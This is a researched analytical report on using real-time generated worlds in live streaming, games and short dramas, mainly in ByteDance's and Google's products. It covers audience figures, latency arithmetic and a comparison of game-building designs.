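Figures for TikTok are less complete. Viewers watched 2.5 billion hours of gaming on TikTok Live in the first half of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier, according to GameSquare (2026), which owns the analytics firm Hatchet. Twitch (2026), the Amazon-owned streaming site, counted 8.6 billion hours from January to the start of September, so TikTok's average monthly total was about two-fifths of Twitch's. TikTok's largest live audience was over 2.1 million people at once, for a question-and-answer session with Madonna (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok and Madonna set in-app livestream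 record*). TikTok also says that almost a third of live viewers later bought a displayed product in a physical shop (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok UK publishes live shopping report*), though some of them would presumably have bought it anyway.

### Games that viewers play through comments and gifts

The simplest gift game, the "PK", needs no special software. Two hosts link their streams for a fixed time, whoever receives more gifts wins, and the loser takes a punishment. According to *行业走向规范 透视秀场主播的机遇与风险*, an investigation by China's state broadcaster (CCTV News, 2026), the format works because it gives casual viewers a reason to pay, either to help a favourite win or to see the other host embarrassed. Wang Yilin, a scholar who spent six months as a full-time host for her research, described a proposal that the loser pour a bottle of water over themselves. Punishments could become stranger from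 one contest to the next.

Comment-driven games turn the contest into software. They took off in China in late 2022, and Douyin offers developers an official way to build them. The host runs the game on a computer and broadcasts its picture, while Douyin passes the stream's comments, likes and gifts to the game as they arrive. In a typical round:

1. A viewer joins one of two armies by typing a number in the comments.
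2. Further comments or likes send out weak soldiers.
3. A cheap gift sends a stronger unit, and an expensive one may send a monster that clears half the field.
4. The game displays the names of the biggest contributors, announces a winner and starts again.

Nobody has to install anything, and a newcomer can join within seconds. The platform, the host and the developer share the gift income. How much these games earn today is unclear. The published summary of the 2026 industry report names group streaming and voice-based shows as areas of growth but doesn't mention these games, which is weak evidence that their boom has passed.

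The format's main fault comes from how it makes money. A close contest brings in more gifts than a settled one, so hosts have reason to prolong it, raise the stakes or invent a rivalry. In July 2026, Douyin announced a campaign against abuses in group streams, including contests and made-up storylines used to push viewers to spend, according to 钛媒体's *抖音启动“清朗·团播乱象整治”专项行动，年内已处置违规3万余人次* (2026). Douyin had also suspended spending on 61,000 accounts that it suspected children were using.

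Even the fixed menu of gifts has caused trouble. On the evening of 9 September, crudely named gifts appeared in Douyin's gift gallery and spread through streams of popular games, some priced at one unit of the platform's currency. 羊城派 (2026) reported in *抖音直播礼物广场惊现擦边虚拟礼物* that Douyin's customer service said it had removed them all. A platform can inspect a gift menu in advance, but a generated world that accepts typed requests would have no such list to inspect.

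### AI hosts

The best-known test of an AI host took place outside ByteDance. On 15 June 2025, digital copies of Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur who became one of China's most famous live-stream salesmen, and of his co-host sold goods for more than six hours on Baidu's shopping platform. Baidu reported 13 million views and sales of 55 million yuan, about $7.7 million. In several categories, the copies drew more orders than the real Luo had in a shorter stream on the same platform a month earlier. The extra hours explain part of the difference, though a digital host can always stream for longer. The result is weaker evidence of how an unknown AI host would perform, because Luo had spent years making his face and jokes familiar.

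Douyin has been more restrictive. Rules it issued in May 2023 required a real person, not AI alone, to drive a virtual host's live interaction. Unless Douyin has since relaxed them, these rules would have barred an AI version of Luo that answered viewers by itself.

The technology has advanced since Luo's stream. Virtual hosts are among the intended uses of *Vidu S1*, the 540p character model from Tsinghua University and the company Shengshu. A user supplies a picture of a person, cartoon or pet, and the model keeps it as a permanent reference so that the character's face doesn't drift. In tests of how well characters followed instructions such as raising the head or giving a thumbs-up, human raters preferred it to the commercial services HeyGen and LemonSlice every time. Its developers trained it on clips with exactly one person and a still or slow-moving camera, which suits a presenter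 at a desk but not a group stream or a host who walks through a generated city. The paper reports how many frames the system generates per second but not how long a character takes to respond.

*Duo* (Cao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a response time for Duo v1, a model that lets a user hold a video call with a generated character who can listen, interrupt and stay silent. Every 17 frames, or 0.71 seconds, a language model receives the user's video and a transcript of their speech and decides whether the character should say something new or wait. It passes its internal state, along with its words, to a second model that generates sound and picture together at 768×576 and 24 frames per second. The system runs on eight data-centre-style processors in a single server.

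The delay ranges from about 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. The decision takes 90 to 160 milliseconds, generation 200 to 450, and transfer and display about 40, for a total of 330 to 650. Decoding the first frames adds about 30. The system also collects input in 0.71-second windows, so a remark that ends just after a window opens has to wait for it to close. Most people would find a 0.4-second delay quick in conversation and notice a 1.4-second delay as a pause.

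Some of Duo's training data came from live streams. Cao and colleagues matched audience comments in real chat logs to the presenter's replies, cropped the picture to remove comments and watermarks, and generated video of an imaginary person asking the question. Where they found no match, they wrote the other half of the conversation. A model trained on this data learns to answer one person at a time. The researchers also discarded live-stream passages with singing, whispering or more than one speaker, all of which are common in entertainment streams.

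Memory is another difficulty for a long show. Duo's picture generator periodically discards its earlier sound and images but keeps the character's reference picture. If a host put on a hat that a viewer had asked for, the hat could disappear at the next reset. In a six-hour sales stream, someone would need to keep a separate record of prices, promises and props.

Duo comes from teams at Ant and Westlake Xinchen, two Chinese companies, according to 机器之心's *两个世界彻底「连上了」！全新世界模型Duo v1开启实时交互* (2026). ByteDance may have a similar system. *DIVE* (2026), a benchmark for continuous two-way interaction, mentions a proprietary system called SeedRealtime, which takes in sound, video and text while producing its own output. The name suggests that it comes from ByteDance's Seed division, but nothing links it to the model in Bloomberg's story.

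### Streams with a generated or restyled picture

In July 2025, the startup Decart released MirageLSD, a model that redraws a live camera feed or game in whatever style the user describes. Decart said it runs at 24 frames per second and processes each frame in under 40 milliseconds. A streamer sitting in an ordinary room could appear in a medieval hall, with their chair redrawn as a throne.

Restyling avoids much of the memory problem because the room is real. When the camera turns back to the chair, the chair is still there, and the model only has to draw it as a throne again. The performer's timing also remains real. But the world can contain only roughly what the room contains, so nobody can walk behind the throne if the chair stands against a wall. Picture quality is still a weakness, even in the restyling system that did best in the StreamEval tests.

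Fully generated scenes have appeared mainly in demonstrations. In one Duo demonstration, a conversation about Hangzhou's West Lake gradually turns a daytime background into the lake at night. In another, the character reaches out and takes a bottle that the user holds towards the screen. ByteDance's paper-plane sequence in October went out to a large audience, but a presenter steered it. These examples show that the picture can change as it airs, but they give almost no evidence of whether an audience would stay for an hour or pay to change it.

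*Nothing, Forever*, a parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, gives some idea of what audiences do with endless generated material. It began running around the clock on Twitch in December 2022, with dialogue from a language model and pictures from an ordinary game engine. At its peak in early 2023, thousands of people watched at once, and much of the fun was in the chat, where viewers quoted the characters' stranger lines to each other. Twitch suspended the channel that February after the lead character made transphobic remarks, and the audience never returned in the same numbers.

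### What a generated world would add

The set is the easiest part of a live stream to replace with a generated one, but doing so adds the least value, because a host with a green screen can already appear to stand on a beach. A generated beach becomes worth paying for when it responds, for example when the tide comes in because viewers asked for it.

Events would change more, because in today's gift games a developer has drawn every monster and written a rule for what it does. With a world model, a viewer could ask for a monster made of the host's lunch, and the host could ask it to dance. But in a fixed game, a viewer who pays for the largest monster gets exactly that monster, which a generated game would struggle to match. If a model carries out only some requests, as current ones do, the platform would have to refund the failures or sell something vaguer than a specific event.

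What the host can do depends on how the system combines the real person with the generated world. It could lay the host's camera image over a generated background. The face and voice would stay real, but the host could not pick up a generated cup, and light from a generated fire would not fall on their skin unless the system added it. Alternatively, the model could redraw the whole picture, including the host. The host could then hold the cup or grow wings, but the face on screen would be a generated likeness with small errors.

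The first arrangement is especially suited to shopping streams. A buyer needs to see the real colour and size of a coat, and a model that redraws the coat may make it look better than it is. A generated street would make a lively backdrop, as long as the image of the coat comes from the camera.

### The host's delay and the viewers' delay

A host who reaches for a generated cup watches the result on a monitor, and will miss if the picture lags by half a second. Differences of tenths of a second between systems therefore matter to the host, as does the 0.05-second figure from Bloomberg's source. Viewers need not notice the lag, because the system can delay the host's voice until the matching picture is ready.

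A viewer's request takes a longer route:

viewer's wait = message upload + wait for a decision + generation + delivery of the picture

Delivery usually accounts for most of the delay. In a common method called HLS, the server cuts the stream into segments, often six seconds long, and the viewer's app typically starts about three segments behind, which adds about 18 seconds. YouTube offers creators faster settings, with a delay of under ten seconds or under five for most viewers. In *Anatomy of a Personalized Livestreaming System* (2016), Bolun Wang and colleagues measured delays on Periscope, Twitter's former streaming app. A direct connection took about 1.4 seconds from end to end, while HLS took nearly 12, more than half of it in the viewer's buffer. Periscope gave the direct connection to roughly the first hundred viewers, who were also the only ones allowed to comment.

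None of these figures is Douyin's, but they allow a rough calculation. Suppose viewers vote in ten-second rounds, so that a vote waits five seconds on average, and that generation takes half a second. Ignoring the upload:

| Delivery method | Delivery | Vote | Generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | 1.4 s | 5 s | 0.5 s | 6.9 s |
| Faster stream | 5 s | 5 s | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
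| Ordinary HLS | 18 s | 5 s | 0.5 s | 23.5 s |

Cutting generation time to 0.05 seconds would shorten the wait by about 7% in the first row and 2% in the last, so a faster model would make little difference to the audience. Viewers also base their choices on a delayed picture, so someone who asks for a bridge may be looking at a river that the host crossed 15 seconds ago.

Because of the delay, viewers should probably be offered requests that will still make sense several seconds later, such as changing the weather, choosing the next destination or deciding who comes through the door. If viewers already expect to wait ten seconds, the system can use two of those seconds to generate an event, check it and try again if it finds an error, such as a dragon with three legs.

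### Turning thousands of requests into one event

*Twitch Plays Pokémon* is still the clearest experiment in shared control. On 12 February 2014, an anonymous Australian programmer connected a Twitch channel's chat to the game *Pokémon Red*. When a viewer typed "up", "left" or the name of a button, the game received that input. More than a million people took part over 16 days, with a peak of about 121,000 at once.

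At first the program carried out commands as they came. The character walked into walls, opened menus for no reason and threw away useful items. One-way ledges were especially difficult because the character had to walk along the edge, and a single "down" would send it back to the start of the path. If a fraction p of commands are "down" and the path takes n steps, the chance of getting through in one attempt is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a ten-step path, that is about 35% if 10% of commands are "down" and 11% if 20% are. The video delay of many seconds added to the difficulty, since even helpful players were correcting mistakes that the character had already moved past.

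After several days the players were stuck in a maze, and the programmer introduced voting. The program collected commands for a short period and carried out the most popular one, so a 20% minority could no longer push the character off a ledge. Progress became possible but slow, and many players hated the new system. They protested by voting for "start9", a command that opened and closed the menu nine times. The programmer then let the audience choose between the original system and voting, which players called anarchy and democracy, and they switched back and forth until they finished the game.

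The protest showed that many players enjoyed the chaos, even though they also wanted to finish the game. They invented a mythology to explain it, including a religion around a fossil that the character kept taking out of its bag. A live show could also use both systems, carrying out individual commands immediately when they are harmless, such as throwing confetti, and holding votes on decisions that would be hard to undo, such as burning down the castle.

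Pokémon had only eight buttons, whereas viewers would send sentences to a generated world. "Make it snow", "winter please" and "cover everything in white" mean the same thing, but a simple count would treat them as three requests. A language model could group such messages by meaning and put the three largest groups to a vote. Whoever designs the grouping would have power over the choices, because a rare but brilliant idea may never reach the list.

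A host can make audience steering workable by reading the comments and picking one, which is how most streams already work. A good host chooses the comment that will make the better scene. This is slow with a large audience, and most commenters will never get an answer. Douyin's two-army games instead turn the viewers' disagreement into the entertainment, so nobody has to resolve it.

Ranking viewers' requests by the price of their gifts is attractive to the platform but risky for the show. 曾 and 费 (2023), in *直播经济中的准社会交往机制*, studied gifts on Douyu, a Chinese streaming site. In some streams, viewers followed the lead of the biggest givers, so larger gifts from those givers raised everyone's giving and the host's income. In others, viewers competed, and larger gifts from the biggest givers drove smaller givers away and held the host's income back. The study didn't cover paying for control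 of a world, but selling control seems likely to encourage competition. A viewer has little reason to pay one yuan for snow if someone else can pay a thousand to change the season to summer. As a compromise, a gift could add an option to a ballot on which every viewer gets one free vote.

### Whether viewers come for a real person

The research on Douyu supports the common objection to AI hosts. 曾 and 费 found that hosts with a closer commercial relationship with their viewers received more in gifts. Interviews by CCTV News show how far viewers expect that relationship to go. One former host, a stand-up comedian, gave some of her regular supporters her private contact details. Supporters pressed her to say whether she loved them, and when one found out she had only pretended to be asleep, he or she berated her all night. Handing that part of the job to software would be a relief, but these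 supporters were paying for the attention of someone who could have given it to somebody else.

In a gentler case from the same investigation, a viewer named Wang Wei bet a host that she couldn't explain Lagrange's mean value theorem, a result in calculus, and promised gifts if she could. She explained it. He then asked about Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which she couldn't explain, but she promised that she would be able to by his next visit. His spending eventually grew from around a hundred yuan to over ten thousand. An AI host would have explained both topics immediately, so there would have been nothing to bet on.

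Viewing figures are less decisive. Gaming streams on YouTube lost nearly 20% of their watch hours in a year while general live streams gained, and chat and everyday-life streams on Twitch have grown as gaming declined, according to Bussey (2026) in *YouTube Phone Companion, Q2 Streaming Stats, Twitch Edit Captions + ZEVENT Raises 32M!*. This fits the idea that people come more for the person than for what is on the screen, but gaming on TikTok Live almost doubled over a similar period.

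The strongest counterexample is Neuro-sama, an AI character on Twitch who talks, sings and plays games through an animated avatar. At the start of 2025, her audience broke the site's record for a "hype train", a burst of paid subscriptions and tips. Viewers clearly will pay to support a host they know is software. But they also come to see her creator, a programmer known as Vedal, who appears alongside her and is often the target of her insults. Luo's digital copy also got its appeal from a real person, Luo himself. Neither case shows that an audience would grow as attached to an AI host with no real person behind it, though selling goods probably requires less attachment than earning gifts.

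For ByteDance's reported model, the objection may matter less than it first appears, because a generated world doesn't need a generated host. A real singer could perform in a storm that the audience had voted for, and viewers could still send her gifts. If the model redrew the singer too, viewers would see a generated face, though her voice and choices would still be real. No public test has measured whether they would keep paying her in that case.

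## Games played inside a generated world

In most games the player's effort has to matter, so the system must keep track of what the player has done and apply the same rules every time. If a locked door turns out to be open on the second visit, a live-stream host can laugh it off, but a player who has just spent ten minutes looking for the key will feel cheated. Google's Genie, which ByteDance uses as a yardstick for its own world models, can now generate places that a player can move through and alter, but it supports only about a minute of play and still loses track of objects. ByteDance's more immediate opportunity is probably small games that an AI model writes once and an ordinary game engine then runs. Pico's new headset already has such a feature.

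### ByteDance's position in games

ByteDance tried to become a major game maker but has since given up much of that ambition. In 2021 its games unit, Nuverse, bought Moonton, the Shanghai studio behind *Mobile Legends: Bang Bang*, a team battle game for phones with a large following in Southeast Asia. In March 2026 ByteDance agreed to sell the studio to Savvy Games Group, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. TechNode's *ByteDance’s sale of Moonton to Saudi Arabia’s Savvy clears Chinese antitrust review* (2026) puts the price at more than $6 billion and reports that China's market regulator finished its review on 29 October and approved the deal without conditions. After the approval, completion still depended on other conditions in the contract, according to 杨 (2026) in *字节跳动出售沐瞳科技获市场监管总局批准，交易价格超 60 亿美元*.

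ByteDance had paid about $4 billion for Moonton. 象先志 (2026) calculates the gain at roughly 8% a year, less than the rise in the price at which ByteDance buys back its employees' stock options, in *字节阿里，都“退游”了*, a commentary on the retreat of Chinese internet companies from games. Moonton released other games under ByteDance, including *Watcher of Realms* and *Magic Chess: Go Go*, but its value still rested on the one hit it had before the purchase. ByteDance's difficulty was therefore finding a second game that people would play for years, whereas a world model would address a different problem, the cost of making scenery.

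ByteDance's remaining strength is distribution. Douyin carries mini-games, which open inside the app without a download and earn money from advertising and small purchases. Someone who sees a clip of a game can start playing it moments later. According to China's game publishers' association, mini-games across all Chinese apps took in about 53.5 billion yuan in 2025, roughly a third more than the year before. Tencent's WeChat is the largest of these apps, and ByteDance does not publish its share.

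Pico's store, which has about 900 games and other apps, serves a far smaller audience. 智东西's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026) reports that Pico has two million individual users worldwide, after ten headsets in ten years. Li Xiaokai, who runs Pico, told the outlet that the industry has five problems beginning with C: content, content, content, comfort and cost. Owners of the new headset can connect a PC or console to play existing games, which helps, but most of those games were designed for a flat screen. ByteDance has a huge mini-game channel, a headset short of content and few studios of its own, so tools that let other people make games would be more useful to it than another attempt at a blockbuster.

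### Genie from 2024 to 2026

The first Genie, in 2024, learned from internet video that had no record of key presses. It inferred a set of possible actions from how the picture changed, according to 字母榜.

In late 2024 the startups Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of the block-building game *Minecraft* in which a model generated every frame. Willison's *Genie 2* notes that players could lose their place just by looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground, because the model then generated a new landscape. Google DeepMind's model Genie 2 followed a month later and could keep some places that had gone out of view. Google DeepMind (2024) presented it mainly as a source of endless training environments for AI agents. That purpose has shaped the whole Genie series, and agents in training benefit from variety even where a player would want fixed rules.

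Genie 3, which Google previewed to a small group of testers in August 2025, produced 720p video at 24 frames per second. Google said that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reached back about one minute. In one demonstration, someone painted a wall, turned away, and found the paint still there when they turned back. Users could also trigger events by typing, such as a change of weather or a new character. 李 reported that at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, Google said the worlds stayed coherent for only about a minute.

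The public got access on 29 January 2026 through a web app, Project Genie. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) described the app as an experimental prototype available only to American subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive AI plan. Subscribers could create a world from text or pictures, explore it, or alter an existing one, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers*. Each session ended after 60 seconds, and the typed events were missing.

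Google released Genie 4 on 27 October and opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It is the first version with sound, which the model generates together with the picture.

| | Genie 3 | Project Genie | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| Picture | 720p, 24 frames per second | Runs on Genie 3 | Not stated |
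| Session | A few minutes | 60 seconds | About a minute |
| Consistency | Visual memory of about a minute | Falls as the session runs | Objects and details can drift |
| Changes during play | Typed events | Movement only | Typed events, camera, characters, sound |
| Sound | None | None | Effects, music and speech |

The session length for Genie 4 comes from the limitations listed on Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge for a longer figure, two minutes of coherent scene, which would still be a short game.

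### What testers found

Project Genie was awkward to play. Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use AI tools, found that players could pass through solid objects and that characters were hard to control and sometimes didn't respond. Complex worlds lagged more. The site said sessions were limited to 60 seconds mainly because quality fell over time. TechSpot reported that The Verge produced worlds much like *Super Mario* and *The Legend of Zelda* before Google's filters began to block such requests.

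In a user's video of Genie 4 that 虎嗅网 describes, a mouse in a suit stands on a Victorian tea table. The user types that a porcupine walks past and that the mouse grows wings and flies. The mouse takes off and lands on a coffee cup while a row of porcupines passes behind. The user can also walk the mouse around with the keyboard and switch between the mouse's view and an outside one.

The faults are easier to find in Google's own footage. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists several that viewers pointed out on the forum Hacker News. A second castle appears in a dragon sequence as the camera moves, and a castle tower changes from square to round within about eleven seconds. A motorcyclist acquires a helmet, although the prompt Google published with the clip gives him none. Viewers' remarks are not a controlled test, but Google selected and shortened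 these clips, so ordinary sessions are unlikely to be more consistent.

Popular AI suggests better tests, such as repeatedly leaving an object behind a wall, doing several other things and coming back for it, then counting the failures. Google has published no such results for Genie 4. ByteDance's October demonstration, which produced a spoon on request, resembles the example of the mouse and its wings, and the reported 20 frames per second would be slightly below Genie 3's rate. But the length of a ByteDance session is still unknown, and session length is the weakest part of Google's system.

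### The fall in game-company shares

Investors reacted to Project Genie within a day. On 30 January 2026 Unity, which makes one of the most widely used game engines, closed about 24% lower. Roblox, a platform for games that its users build, lost about 13%, and Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, about 8%.

Unity's chief executive, Matt Bromberg, replied that a world model's output varies unpredictably, so it cannot by itself support games that need a consistent, repeatable experience. He expected developers to bring generated scenes into Unity and refine them there. A few days later, Take-Two's president, Karl Slatoff, told investors that Genie was not a game engine and looked more like interactive video.

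Both men had shares to defend, but they described the product accurately. TechSpot, which had no stake, also called it more a proof of concept than an engine. Investors may reasonably have been looking past the prototype to its successors. Genie 4 arrived only nine months later with sound and live changes, but by Google's own figures a session still lasted about a minute. Google has made faster progress on a scene's contents than on its duration, which an engine's customers depend on.

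### A picture of a game and the state of a game

A game engine stores a list of facts called the state: where everything is, how much health each character has, what the player is carrying, and what the score is. Rules determine how each action changes those facts, and the engine draws the picture from the result:

new state = rules(old state, action)

picture = draw(new state)

As far as anyone outside Google knows, a model like Genie has no separate list of this kind. It works from recent pictures and the player's latest action.

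In a game with a locked door and a key, picking up the key changes one value stored by the engine, "has key", from false to true. The player might then wander around a garden for two minutes or switch the console off for a month. When the player tries the door, the engine looks up the value and opens the door, regardless of how long ago the player found the key or whether it is visible.

For a frame predictor, consider two players. Anna picked up the key and put it in her pocket, and Ben never found it. Both then walk the same path through the garden for two minutes, so the pictures leading up to the door are the same. If the model can use only the last minute of video, it receives identical input for both players and must give both the same chance of success:

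p(door opens | Anna's last minute) = p(door opens | Ben's last minute)

Suppose that in similar training videos the door opened seven times out of ten. Anna then has a 30% chance of being locked out despite having the key, and Ben has a 70% chance of getting in without it. Better picture quality would not help, because the input doesn't include who has the key. A longer memory would help Anna at this door, but it might still be too short if she found a key in the first hour and needed it in the third.

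A designer could keep the fact in view by showing a small key in the corner of the screen, which the model would copy from frame to frame. Google researchers saw a similar effect in GameNGen, a 2024 model that generated the shooter *Doom*. It received only about three seconds of earlier frames, yet health and ammunition persisted far longer because the numbers were always on the screen.

But the model has to copy the icon correctly in every frame. At 24 frames per second, ten minutes of play takes 14,400 frames. If the model loses the icon once in 10,000 frames on average and never restores it, the chance that the key survives is 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰⁰, or about 24%. For a 99% chance, the error rate would have to be no more than about one in 1.4 million frames. Real errors are not this regular, but the calculation shows why a model that looks almost perfect can still lose the player's items.

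Typed requests create another problem. If Ben types "I unlock the door", a model that follows instructions well may show the door opening. This is useful for storytelling, but a game has to be able to reject a player's request. 郑佳美 (2026) describes the same risk in robot training in *拉爆游戏引擎？深度拆解 Genie 4*, an analysis for the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. An instruction that asks for a successful grasp can lead the model to show one, whether or not the robot's hand was in the right place.

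Other ordinary features of games depend on stored state as well:

- **Scores.** Google's showcase includes a ski run whose prompt allows for coin-like targets. Drawing the coins is much easier than counting them, and Google says legible text often appears only if it was in the initial description, which is a bad start for a number that has to change.
- **Saving.** An engine writes its list of facts to a small file. A generator could store its recent frames and internal data and resume from there, but Anna's key would be missing from the file too.
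- **Repeatability.** With the same inputs and the same random numbers, a computer can in principle reproduce a generated session exactly. That doesn't help someone practising a difficult jump, who presses the button slightly later each time and needs the gap to stay the same width.
- **Fairness.** In a ranked match of *Mobile Legends*, two players who do the same thing in the same situation must get the same result, or the ranking means nothing. Several players must also agree on where everything is, which is harder still when a model draws a view for each of them.

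Some play needs very little stored state. Playing with the winged mouse, for example, involves no winning or losing. 字母榜 argues that an endless space without goals, characters, conflict or rhythm is still only a space. Stored state doesn't supply those things, so someone has to design a reason for players to want to open the door.

### Gemini as a referee

Google has begun to pair Genie 4 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general AI model that monitors the frames Genie 4 produces. Gemini divides a complicated request into steps, checks whether each step has happened, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a kitchen fire, where smoke should follow the flames, then the sprinklers should start, and then people should react. Such a model could also keep a written note that Anna has the key, which would last longer than any window of frames.

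Google has not disclosed whether Gemini keeps such notes. Even if it does, its information comes from the picture. 郑佳美 discusses one of Google's examples, in which a robot arm lowers a pipette, releases liquid and rises again. The arm may complete the movement without any liquid reaching its target, and a referee that checks only the movement would record a success. With Genie 4 the check can become circular, because one model generates the success that the instructions call for and another accepts the generated picture as proof.

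The referee also reacts more slowly than the picture changes. In another of 郑佳美's examples, Gemini detects a red light and sends a command for a motorcycle to slow down, but the motorcycle has moved on by the time the command arrives. Commands can carry a time stamp so that the system discards stale ones. For a board game such as checkers, a separate program could enforce legal moves and decide who has won. If that program reads the positions of the pieces from the generated picture, it will repeat any mistakes in the picture, so it is safer to store the positions first and generate the picture from them.

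### Three ways to build a game with a generator

Developers can have the model run the whole game, have an engine track the game's state while the model draws it, or have a model write a game that an engine runs.

| | Fully generated | Engine with a generated picture | Generated code and 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key is recorded | In recent frames, if at all | In the engine | In the engine |
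| The AI's work during play | Every frame | Every frame | None, unless the player asks for a change |
| A new object on request | At once, with unreliable behaviour | After the engine has an entry for it | After a model has written or built it |
| Typical failure | The world changes without cause | The picture contradicts the engine | The program has bugs or is dull |
| Example | Genie 4 | Live restyling of an existing game | Pico's one-sentence mini-games |

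With **full generation**, a player can ask for things that no developer planned, such as wings, a flood or a moon made of glass, and see them within moments. Google announced at its 2026 developer conference that it was extending Genie to Street View locations, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. A player might then fly a dragon down their own road, though Google concedes that it cannot yet reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. The system doesn't guarantee that rules will hold, so a locked door may not stay locked. Each player also needs an expensive stream of new frames for as long as the game lasts.

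**An engine with a generated picture** keeps the guarantee, because the engine decides whether the door is open. It passes this to the model as a rough 3D view, a list of facts or both, and the model turns it into a finished image. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can do the model's part offline, generating a finished clip from an untextured 3D mock-up that fixes the characters' poses, their movements and the camera. Decart's restyling model already redraws a running game in real time. Combining the two would let a small studio build a game out of grey boxes and have it look like a film, a woodcut or a clay animation.

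The weak point is the connection between the engine and the model. 郑佳美 describes a case in which the event log records a door as shut but the model draws it open. The engine is right by definition, but the player believes the picture and walks into an invisible door. A bridge drawn slightly too wide can cause the same problem. Generating the image also takes longer than rendering it on an ordinary graphics chip, so the screen always lags slightly behind what an opponent is doing. The system also allows less freedom than the first design. If someone asks for a giant spoon to climb, the engine needs a spoon with a solid shape before the model can usefully draw one.

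With **generated code and 3D objects**, the AI does its work before the game begins. Pico's new headset generates a 3D mini-game, app, object or whole scene from a one-sentence description. Pico developed this with ByteDance's Seed division and calls it "vibe coding" for 3D content. In vibe coding, a person describes the result and an AI model writes the program. Whether the player has a key is then an ordinary stored value, as in any other game.

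ByteDance can also supply the objects. In April 2026, Seed released Seed3D 2.0, its newest generator of 3D models, with leading results for both shape and surface texture. In September, 影眸科技, a company ByteDance has invested in, launched Hyper3D WorldGen, which turns a picture of a scene into separate 3D objects. The separation is important for games because a program can't open a door that is part of the same object as the wall.

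A finished program costs almost nothing to run again and works on modest hardware. Its maker can fix mistakes or adjust the difficulty, and a platform can inspect it before anyone plays. But the game contains only what the program provides for. A player who wants the mouse to grow wings must wait for new code, which may break something else. If games are cheap to make, the store may also fill with near-identical ones. 字母榜 makes a related point about generated worlds, saying that once they are easy to make, the scarce skill is knowing what is worth making.

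### Which design suits which game

Generated code is the best choice today for casual mini-games. A puzzle or an obstacle course needs few objects and simple rules, and a hit on Douyin may have to run on millions of phones at once. Pico's version is a small test of the idea because few people own the headset, but the approach requires neither a headset nor a real-time world model. ByteDance could fill its mini-game channel with generated games without releasing the model that Bloomberg described.

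Full generation still makes sense here, because a mini-game may last only a minute and much of its appeal is surprise. Flying a paper plane through a room the player has just described would be fun a few times even if the furniture changed. The designer should choose goals that the app can measure without relying on the picture, such as a time limit, a maximum number of typed requests, or a vote by other players for the funniest world. A leaderboard for distance flown would bring back the problems of the locked door, because the app would have to judge the distance from the picture.

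Large games need an engine. Players put hundreds of hours into them, spend money on items and compete with each other, so a player who loses an item will complain, and losses across many players would cause a scandal. The least risky option for studios is to use generated code and objects during production, which doesn't change how the finished game works. Generating the picture on top of the engine is more ambitious, but it could let a ten-person team make scenes that now take hundreds of artists. Large studios, however, spend years deciding exactly how a face or a street should look, and they may not want a model to redraw it 24 times a second. ByteDance is exiting Moonton, so it will have little chance to try this on a big game of its own and would have to persuade other studios to try it.

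Full generation now works best for prototyping, a use Google was already proposing in 2024. A designer with a sketch of a flooded cathedral can walk around in it within minutes and find that it feels cramped before anyone builds it. If the model adds an extra tower, it does no harm because the team will throw the test away, and a minute is often long enough to judge the mood.

A generated world is much less useful for testing how a game plays. If a jump feels right, the designer cannot look up the gravity or the height of the ledge and copy the numbers into the real game, and the next attempt may feel different. A rough version in code looks worse, but the designer can look up those numbers, and the team can keep what it has built. A studio would sensibly use both, giving the generated world to the artists and the coded version to the people designing the jump.

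## Short dramas that a viewer can enter or change

A generated drama can avoid many of the problems of a generated game because it doesn't have to keep score or track which doors a player can open. But short dramas hold their audience through tight editing, and a viewer who can wander about or talk back disrupts it. Most of the changes viewers might want also don't need a real-time model. If viewers choose at the end of an episode what happens next, a producer can make the next episode with the version of Seedance that ByteDance already sells.

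### How Hongguo earns from short dramas

A typical short drama has dozens of episodes, each lasting a minute or two and ending on a cliffhanger. *红果月均使用时长超8300亿分钟，短剧创作者赚钱更难了*, an investigation by 邹 and 谭 (2026) for the business magazine Caijing, describes some reliable plots: a woman takes revenge, a downtrodden man rises, or someone with a secret identity humiliates the people who looked down on them.

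One of this year's hits, *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, sends five modern soldiers back about a thousand years with a dwindling supply of ammunition. It began on 22 August and had reached 1,000 episodes by November (Xinhua, *China's AI short-drama boom*, 2026). A team of six, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, makes it with AI. Xinhua reports 4 billion total views and Lucia (2026), in *Hongguo is booming. What does that mean for Douyin?*, reports 12 billion, probably because the two counts cover different platforms.

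Hongguo shows its dramas free, sells advertising and shares the income with producers. In May, Douyin's vice-president Li Liang denied rumours of a general charge and said an optional paid tier covered only a few titles, the news site DoNews reported. The app had 430 million users in September, more than any other ByteDance app in China except Douyin. In July and August, 177 million people opened it on an average day and watched for about 151 minutes each, longer than the average Douyin user spent on Douyin. Nearly nine in ten Hongguo users also use Douyin, which sends viewers to Hongguo. ByteDance's web-fiction app Tomato Novel supplies many of the stories.

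ByteDance does not publish Hongguo's revenue. 巨潮WAVE's *红果短剧掀了所有人的桌子* (2026), a commentary, puts its advertising income at around 20 billion yuan without naming the period. Suppose that this is one year's income, and that people watch all year as much as they did in July and August, when they averaged 832 billion minutes a month. Hongguo would then earn

20 billion yuan ÷ 166 billion hours ≈ 0.12 yuan per hour of viewing

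which is less than two US cents. The estimate is rough, but it fits what producers receive. Ten thousand views of a 90-second episode add up to 250 hours, or about 30 yuan of advertising. Hongguo's exclusive partners have received up to 30% of the income, which would be 9 yuan here, and one producer told 邹 and 谭 that 10,000 views now bring in only a few yuan. If ByteDance generated a free drama separately for each viewer, it would have to pay for the computing out of that 0.12 yuan an hour.

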